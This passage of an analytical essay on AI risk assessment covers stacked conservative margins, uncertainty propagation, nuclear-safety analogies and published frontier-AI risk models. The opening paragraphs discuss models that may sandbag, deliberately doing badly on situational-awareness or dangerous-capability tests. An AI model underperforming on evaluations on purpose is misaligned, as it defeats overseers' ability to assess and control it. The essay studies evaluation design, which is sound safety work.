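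This difficulty arose in Google DeepMind's safety case, in which the company argued that its model lacked the situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested) needed for scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the tests recorded whether the model took actions such as changing a configuration file or reading logs. A model that lacked awareness would get the same score as one that was aware but chose not to act. The reviewers found meaningful support for the claim in only two of the five tests. They also objected that the argument is circular, because even a modestly aware model would have the means and the incentive to do badly on a test of awareness.

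Evaluation awareness and its effect on the strength of a safety argument are documented, but there is no documented case of a sandbagging model passing a dangerous-capability test and then causing harm.

### When testing stops

Anthropic writes in the Opus 5 card that once the mitigations for a threshold are in place, determining precisely whether a model has crossed it is "less consequential", and that the company may discuss the question in less detail. It may also omit expensive studies such as uplift trials for models that do not push the capability frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment.

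A cautious assumption that ends testing early could leave the developer unprepared for the next threshold, because the developer would miss the warning signs of the next dangerous ability.

Anthropic's record mostly contradicts this fear. It already treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but still ran automated tests for both CB-1 and CB-2, the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, it used both automated and human-run evaluations for CB-2, and an outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, examined the outcome. The two thresholds concern different abilities, so another trial with novices might reveal little about whether a model can replace a leading specialist. A developer that skips that trial can put the effort into harder tests.

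A smaller sign of trouble is that, to MCNAIR's knowledge, the newest automated CB-2 test in the Mythos 5.1 assessment dated from the Opus 4.8 system card of May 2026. The review also lists dependence on human-intensive evaluations as an issue. Automated tests have not reliably ranked Anthropic's best models. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on them, and slightly better on some, so Anthropic needed additional evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was stronger. If a developer uses automated results to decide which models push the frontier, and runs the expensive studies only on those models, it could skip a study that it needed. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi judged that Anthropic had been right to keep that model under its existing safeguards, but that its process was "breaking down" and might not reach the right answer for Opus 5. This is one commentator's judgement, and it concerns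 the quality of the testing more than its quantity.

### One margin for several surprises

An AI developer could do what UK nuclear operators did when they answered each unexpected finding with the same conservatism. The invented model has a central time-horizon estimate of 12.7 hours and a threshold of 40 hours. Its developer might find that better scaffolding raises the time horizon by a factor of 1.5, that a recount of its cheating raises it by a factor of 1.6, and that fine-tuning raises it by a factor of 2 more than expected. Each discovery alone leaves the estimate at 25 hours or less, so the developer can truthfully say that the margin covers it. Together they raise the estimate to 61 hours, which is above the threshold.

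The closest documented case is Anthropic's 2024 review, in which the company admitted that its elicitation was weak and that it had not properly established its sixfold buffer. A staff member defended the weak elicitation by pointing to the models' distance from the thresholds, which is also the natural defence of the buffer. Each defence may have been right, but nobody published a calculation of whether the remaining distance covered both failures at once.

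The European code makes it easier to overuse a safety margin by accident, because it doesn't rule out a single allowance for all the uncertainties it lists. However, Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often include no margin when they apply their thresholds, which is a more basic problem than overusing one. Developers also replace their models every few months and measure each new one, while a nuclear plant may operate for decades on the same safety case. Frequent replacement protects closed models better than open-weight ones, which stay in use as attackers' techniques improve.

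### Telling a wasteful stack from a misleading one

A stack of conservative assumptions misleads if one of them lowers the assessed danger for some decision that depends on the result. If every assumption overstates the danger, the stack is only wasteful. The invented stack that gave 50 hours, when the 95th percentile was 28, would have triggered safeguards some months early and done no other harm.

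An assessor can check by asking, for every assumption, whether raising it always raises the assessed danger, for every decision that uses the result. If D is the assessed danger for one decision and x is the assumption, D must never fall as x increases over its plausible range, and this has to hold for each decision separately. Here the check gives different answers for different decisions:

| Assumption raised | Assessed danger rises for | Assessed danger falls or stays the same for |
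|---|---|---|
| Rating of an existing model | Safeguards on that model | The next model's added risk over it |
| Skill of the assumed attacker | Whether anyone could cause the harm | How much help the model gives |
| Multiplier on the test score | A model that tried its best | A model that deliberately scored zero |
| Frequency of testing | Growth between tests | Ability, if hurried evaluators elicit less of it |

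The frequency of testing is the best-documented case in AI, because Anthropic found that its three-month interval came at the expense of thorough evaluations.

Reactor analysts can run this check by changing an input and rerunning the accident simulation. AI assessors seldom have a model of the whole path from test score to harm, so they usually have to reason about whether each assumption raises or lowers the estimated risk. They should try middle values as well as extremes, and change related assumptions together. For example, an allowance for better elicitation should apply to the baseline model as well as the new one, because raising only the baseline's score can make the new model look harmless. The check covers only assumptions that someone has written down, so it cannot reveal a threat that the assessment left out.

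## Ways to keep a margin without stacking margins

There are four ways to keep a safety margin without multiplying one cautious figure by another. In order of increasing work, an assessor can write down every assumption, publish a best estimate beside the cautious result, use cautious values for only two inputs, or calculate the full distribution of the result and choose one confidence level at the end. An assessor can check the direction of an assumption only after someone has written it down.

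### A list of assumptions

The list needs a row for every assumption, with the best estimate the assumption replaces, the uncertainty it covers, and whether it raises or lowers the assessed danger for each decision. UK nuclear regulators expect something close to this. Their principles, as the Safety Case Forum quotes them, say a safety case should identify its optimisms and uncertainties, how much they matter, and any conservatism it claims.

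When two rows cover the same uncertainty, the assessor should remove one. In the hypothetical assessment of a model with a 5-hour time horizon, doing so cut the stacked result from 50 hours to 25 without any new testing.

The direction of each assumption needs its own column because "conservative" can mean either overstating or understating the harm. Anterola and colleagues use it both ways in their estimate of the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They call their model conservative about the number of attacks because autonomous AI could launch far more than they assume, so the model understates the harm. They also call it conservative to ignore AI's help to defenders, which overstates the harm. They conclude that their total is an upper bound, but it may not be one if they assume too few attacks.

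A list of assumptions also has to be kept up to date. Participants in a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues wanted each assumption stored with its evidence and a confidence level, so that the people maintaining a risk model know which entries to revisit when something changes. A much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a new evaluation result would prompt a review. The participants thought that reviewing only on a fixed schedule would mean too few updates in fast periods and wasted work in slow ones.

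The main weakness of a list is that it shows which assumptions are cautious but not how cautious they are. The Forum notes that nuclear analysts usually choose a cautious value for the fraction of material released in an accident, and that in general nobody knows how cautious it is. A list can also label an assumption conservative when it isn't. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their example safety case for misuse safeguards, admit that some are false, and maintain that a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that a novice needs at least two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm. If some novices could do it in one week, the assumption would understate the risk by leaving them out. The safety case relies on expert judgement to show that such assumptions are conservative.

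### A best estimate beside the conservative result

An assessor can multiply the best estimates together and publish the result next to the cautious one. For the 5-hour model, these results are 12.7 hours and 50 hours. If the threshold is 40 hours, readers can see that the model exceeds it only with the cautious allowances.

The Forum recommends this comparison to show how much caution was applied. It also advises operators to replace caution of unknown size with a stated margin, which is more useful if later findings start to erode it. A realistic figure also makes mistakes easier to notice. If an analyst calculates a dose above 2 sieverts from material generally considered low-hazard, the Forum suspects a calculation error. An assessor who gets 50 hours for a model that nobody has seen complete a week's work should be equally suspicious.

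The Forum advises analysts to search hard for unnecessary caution when a cautious dose estimate falls between 20 and 40 mSv, just above the 20 mSv threshold. If the estimate is 19 mSv, it advises against rounding up for safety, since the real dose is more likely to be 1.9 or even 0.19 mSv.

Looking for excess caution when a result is just over the limit is reasonable in a single case but risky as a habit. An analyst who checks only those results will move some below the limit that belong above it, as a reactor operator could by rerunning a failed set of calculations with new random numbers. AI developers have a commercial reason to check only the results that are too high. A developer that reviews its assumptions when a model is slightly over a threshold should review them as thoroughly when a model is slightly under.

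Publishing two figures has other limits. The "best estimate" may contain caution that nobody has noticed, as it did for the UK operator whose worst-case doses were 200 times higher. People can also quote whichever figure suits them. Finally, the two figures don't include a probability. The chance that the true value exceeds 50 hours is about 1 in 440 if the three allowances are independent, and 1 in 20 if they rise and fall together.

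### Cautious values for two inputs

Jamali, who favours the mean as the standard value for an uncertain input, suggests that analysts who cannot calculate the full distribution set one or two inputs at bounding values and use the mean for nearly all the rest. According to Jamali, the result is comparable to the true 95th percentile. The Safety Case Forum adapted this rule for UK sites, recommending values at about the 95th percentile for typically two inputs and means for all the others.

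For the 5-hour model, the assessor might set elicitation and compute growth at their pessimistic values of 2 and 2.5, and fine-tuning at its mean of about 1.35. Multiplying 5 hours by these values gives 33.6 hours and requires no data beyond the three ranges. This estimate is below the 40-hour threshold and about 20% above the true 95th percentile of 28 hours, whereas the stacked estimate is almost 80% above it.

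UK regulators already divide accident analysis in a similar way, expecting cautious estimates of the consequences but a best estimate of how often faults inside a plant will occur. They expect a cautious frequency only for natural hazards, mainly because the data on extreme events are poor. Someone assessing an AI model could likewise be cautious about what it lets an attacker do and realistic about how many people will attempt an attack.

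The rule works less well when the inputs are very uncertain. In the Forum's example, each of three inputs could be ten times worse than its best estimate. If the best estimates are medians and the bounding values are 95th percentiles, setting two inputs to their bounding values and the third to its mean gives a result 266 times the best estimate, while the true 95th percentile is 54 times. Setting only one input to its bounding value and the other two to their means gives 71 times, which is much closer.

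Choosing the wrong inputs to bound is a more dangerous mistake because the answer can come out too low. Suppose the 95th percentile of one input is ten times its median, and the 95th percentiles of two others are only 1.25 times theirs. An analyst who uses the 95th percentile for the two narrow inputs and the mean for the wide one gets 4.2 times the median, which is at about the 84th percentile. The estimate therefore has a 16% chance of being too low, even though the analyst followed the rule. To avoid this, the analyst has to know which uncertainties are largest, and in AI these may be the ones with the fewest measurements.

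The choice of bound also matters. In the Forum's set of 10,000 waste consignments, the 90th percentile was more than six times the mean. The Forum prefers not to rely on the highest result so far, because a new sample can exceed it and reopen the whole case. An AI assessor who used the largest recorded elicitation gain would have the same problem whenever someone found a better prompt.

Finally, the rule assumes that the inputs are fairly independent. In the 5-hour example, 33.6 hours is at or above the 95th percentile only if the correlation between each pair of allowances is below about 0.26.

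### One confidence level at the end

In full propagation, the assessor gives every allowance a probability distribution, specifies how the allowances depend on one another, and calculates the distribution of the result. The assessor then compares a chosen percentile of that distribution with the threshold. Reactor analysts take this approach when they aim for 95% confidence that 95% of possible results are below a limit. They use few runs because each one simulates a whole accident. The AI example needs only a multiplication, so a laptop can do 100,000 random draws in seconds.

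The margin then depends on one visible choice, the confidence level. If the allowances are independent, the bound for the 5-hour model is 23.5 hours at 90% confidence, 28 at 95% and 39 at 99%. An official who thinks 95% is too lax can ask for 99% without changing any of the technical inputs.

The table compares the four results and gives the chance that the true value is higher than each of them.

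| Method | Result | If the allowances are independent | If they rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 12.7 hours | 50% | 50% |
| Full propagation, 95%, independent | 28 hours | 5% | 17% |
| Two cautious inputs | 33.6 hours | 2.2% | 12% |
| Stack | 50 hours | 0.2% | 5% |

As the last column shows, an assessor who wrongly assumes independence for convenience can report 95% confidence when the correct figure is 83%. Working out the dependence is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 3 pairs for 3 inputs to 10 for 5 and 45 for 10. An assessor who doesn't know the correlations can at least publish both extremes, which here are 28 and 50 hours. The distributions can also be wrong, and the confidence level doesn't reflect any input the assessor has left out.

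### How far AI risk models have got

AI researchers have begun to build models of this type, but most still produce single figures. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the yearly harm from misuse is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, f(t) is the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t. The risk that an AI assistant adds is R with the assistant minus R without it. Safeguards enter through the time. An attacker who needs r requests and can use Q a day would finish in r/Q days with an unprotected assistant. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, which Clymer and colleagues estimate from paid testers' attempts.

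Suppose ten people try each year, and the work takes 100 days with an assistant that has no safeguards. If 30% of them would persist that long and 10% of those who finish succeed, the expected number of successes is 0.3 a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only 12% would persist for 160 days, the expected number falls to 0.12. If 0.05 successes a year would happen without any assistant, the safeguards reduce the assistant's added risk from 0.25 to 0.07 expected successes a year.

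Clymer and colleagues then call for experts to estimate every parameter conservatively, which stacks the margins again. Doubling both the number of attempts and the damage quadruples the estimate. A cautious expert has to lower the chance of success without the assistant, because the model subtracts it and raising it would make the assistant look safer. The time that attackers are willing to spend has no reliably cautious direction, since longer persistence can mean more successes with the assistant, but very patient attackers might succeed without it. The paper's simulations vary when attempts begin but use one set of parameter values, so they don't give a confidence level for the estimate. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than no model.

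In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues made a similar calculation for cyberattacks, in a proposal for thresholds that all developers could share. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By their calculation, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law on catastrophic AI risk, although the law's figure is for one incident and theirs is a yearly total.

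Almost every input is the researchers' own judgement. They fitted the figures for ten types of attack so that the total would match the $500 billion, and they have no source for the factors that represent restricted access. They have not yet carried the uncertainties through to the result. But they check which conclusions hold when the inputs change, which is useful even without a full distribution. About $49.7 billion of the harm comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing, where defenders also use AI. Removing all of it leaves about $18 billion. Since the results scale with the cost of cybercrime, the low end of the interval gives $13.6 billion of added harm. Both figures are far above $1 billion, so the conclusion about public access doesn't depend on the cautious choices.

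The conclusion about restricted access does depend on which estimate is used. To stay under $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level at the central estimate, about 7% at the low end of the interval and 0.7% at the high end. Nobody has measured whether identity checks and monitoring achieve any of these reductions.

Anterola and colleagues' proposed trigger for cyber safeguards uses none of the dollar figures. Testers run a model several times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a fixed computing budget, and the developer must add safeguards if a lower confidence bound on the completion rate is above zero. One lucky run can still trigger the safeguards, which the bound was meant to prevent, because the exact bound they use is above zero whenever the model completes the attack even once. Requiring the bound to exceed 5% would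 take three successes in ten attempts. The trigger avoids stacking by making no allowance for weak elicitation or larger budgets, and all of its caution comes from the low threshold.

For biological weapons, the same proposal specifies nearly full propagation. The trigger would combine uncertain estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and it would fire if the 90th percentile of the result exceeded a preset limit, such as a doubling of the chance of success. The help would also have to come at the stages that hold attackers back, such as acquiring and delivering the agent. Anterola and colleagues describe this as a target, since nobody has the estimates it needs. They also show that a model's structure can bias the result regardless of the inputs. If an attacker has three independent ways to acquire a material, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of acquiring it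 is 27%. A model that includes only one route understates that chance by almost two-thirds.

In a workshop report that draws on 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, usually without justification. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so the chances of success at successive steps of an attack tend to rise together. The participants also worried that risk models cover only a few scenarios and may give a lower bound on the total risk, in which case a model's 95th percentile would not be the 95th percentile of the risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions and using the disagreements between them to help identify which assumptions matter.

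Compounding also makes safety cases less reliable than they appear. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of an argument that a model cannot cause serious cyber harm. The argument has seven components and fails if any one of them is wrong. To be 95% confident in the whole, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the power 7 is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% where a component depends on a guess about the future, and they expect high confidence in a complete safety case to be even harder to reach.

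Their calculation assumes a single chain of independent components. Several separate arguments for the same claim could raise confidence, and so could a more modest claim. For example, a developer could argue that the chance of damage above a certain amount is at most a stated percentage, instead of arguing that the model poses no unacceptable risk. The uncertainty is then part of the claim, as it is in full propagation, and the developer doesn't need to add a margin to every step that supports it.

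Barrett and colleagues used language models instead of human experts to estimate some of the probabilities, because others can repeat the procedure. Jackson and colleagues warn that this could be circular, since developers would be using AI systems to judge the risks of AI systems.

### The case against copying the nuclear method

Reactor analysts adopted realistic calculation partly because stacking was wasteful, but also, according to the IAEA, because experimental data accumulated and computer programs improved. AI assessment in 2026 is closer to the earlier stage, when analysts relied on cautious inputs because they lacked data.

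AI assessors will probably find it harder to leave that stage. Nobody can check a forecast of AI catastrophe against past catastrophes, as insurers check flood models against flood records. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues point out that researchers have observed too few attacks to calibrate estimates of their number, chance of success or harm. AI models also change quickly. A measurement of how much fine-tuning improves one model may not apply to the model released three months later, whereas a test of how steam cools hot metal remains valid. Experts have to fill the gaps with guesses, and a detailed risk model can make those guesses look like measurements. Jackson and colleagues report that small changes in poorly known inputs can change the result greatly.

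The problem is worse when the allowances share causes. A developer that treated the allowances for elicitation and fine-tuning as independent would get a lower figure and a false impression of rigour. On this view, crudely stacking the allowances at least errs on the side of safety.

Stacking margins relies on the same guesses as propagating the uncertainty, but leaves them unstated. In the 5-hour example, the pessimistic factors of 2, 2 and 2.5 are an assessor's guesses at three 95th percentiles. Multiplying them and calling the result a 95th percentile assumes that the allowances rise and fall together perfectly, which nobody has measured either. Propagation needs only one more input than stacking, how closely the allowances are related, and the assessor can state a range for it.

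The reply is right about the arithmetic, and it answers the worry that developers will manipulate their probability distributions until a model passes. Developers could manipulate stacked factors too, because no AI regulator prescribes their values the way US nuclear regulators did in 1974. But the reply doesn't show that a full distribution is worth the effort. When the only evidence for an input is one expert's opinion, drawing a bell curve around it adds no knowledge. Publishing the best estimate and the two extremes gives a reader most of the benefit.

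Assessors can also validate parts of a risk model without waiting for a disaster. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing its estimates with randomised trials of single steps, such as how much a novice gains from an AI system. Retesting older AI models with better tools would show how large past elicitation gaps were. These results would replace some of the opinions with data, though only for the AI models that researchers tested.

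### Matching the method to the distance from the threshold

Under paragraph 1.7 of SSG-2 (2009 edition), a simple conservative analysis is enough when the margin to the limit is large, but when the margin is smaller the IAEA calls for a best-estimate analysis to find out how much conservatism the calculation contains.

The rule suits AI well because assessors test many models and most thresholds are a long way above some of them. It would give these choices for a 40-hour threshold and the three allowances in the example:

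| Measured time horizon | Where the model stands | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | Below the threshold even with the full stack | Stop there and keep the list of assumptions |
| 4 to 7 hours | Over with the stack, but below at 95% confidence if the allowances are independent | Study how the allowances are related, or measure one of them |
| 7 to 16 hours | Over at 95% confidence, though the best estimate is below | Add safeguards unless new measurements narrow the uncertainty |
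| Over 16 hours | The best estimate is over | Add safeguards |

Better statistics can change the verdict only for scores in the second row. A model that scores 3 hours passes by every method, and one that scores 10 hours fails at 95% confidence by every method that allows for the uncertainty. The ranges depend on the allowances. A pass in the first row is reassuring only if every assumption raises the assessed danger and the assessor has not missed a threat. A developer that intends to install the safeguards anyway can also skip the detailed analysis, as long as it doesn't report the cautious result as a finding about the model.

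For a model in the second row, a measurement is often more useful than a better calculation. The Safety Case Forum advises analysts to identify the largest contributors to uncertainty early and to collect data on them before decisions are due. Suppose the developer of the 5-hour model fine-tunes it as an attacker would and finds a gain of 1.1, with little uncertainty. The stacked result falls from 50 hours to 27.5, which is under the threshold even if the two remaining allowances rise and fall together, so the developer no longer needs to know their correlation. If the gain turned out to be 2, the central estimate would rise to 19.5 hours and the 95th percentile to about 38 hours with independent allowances, so the model would be much closer to the threshold than the developer had thought.
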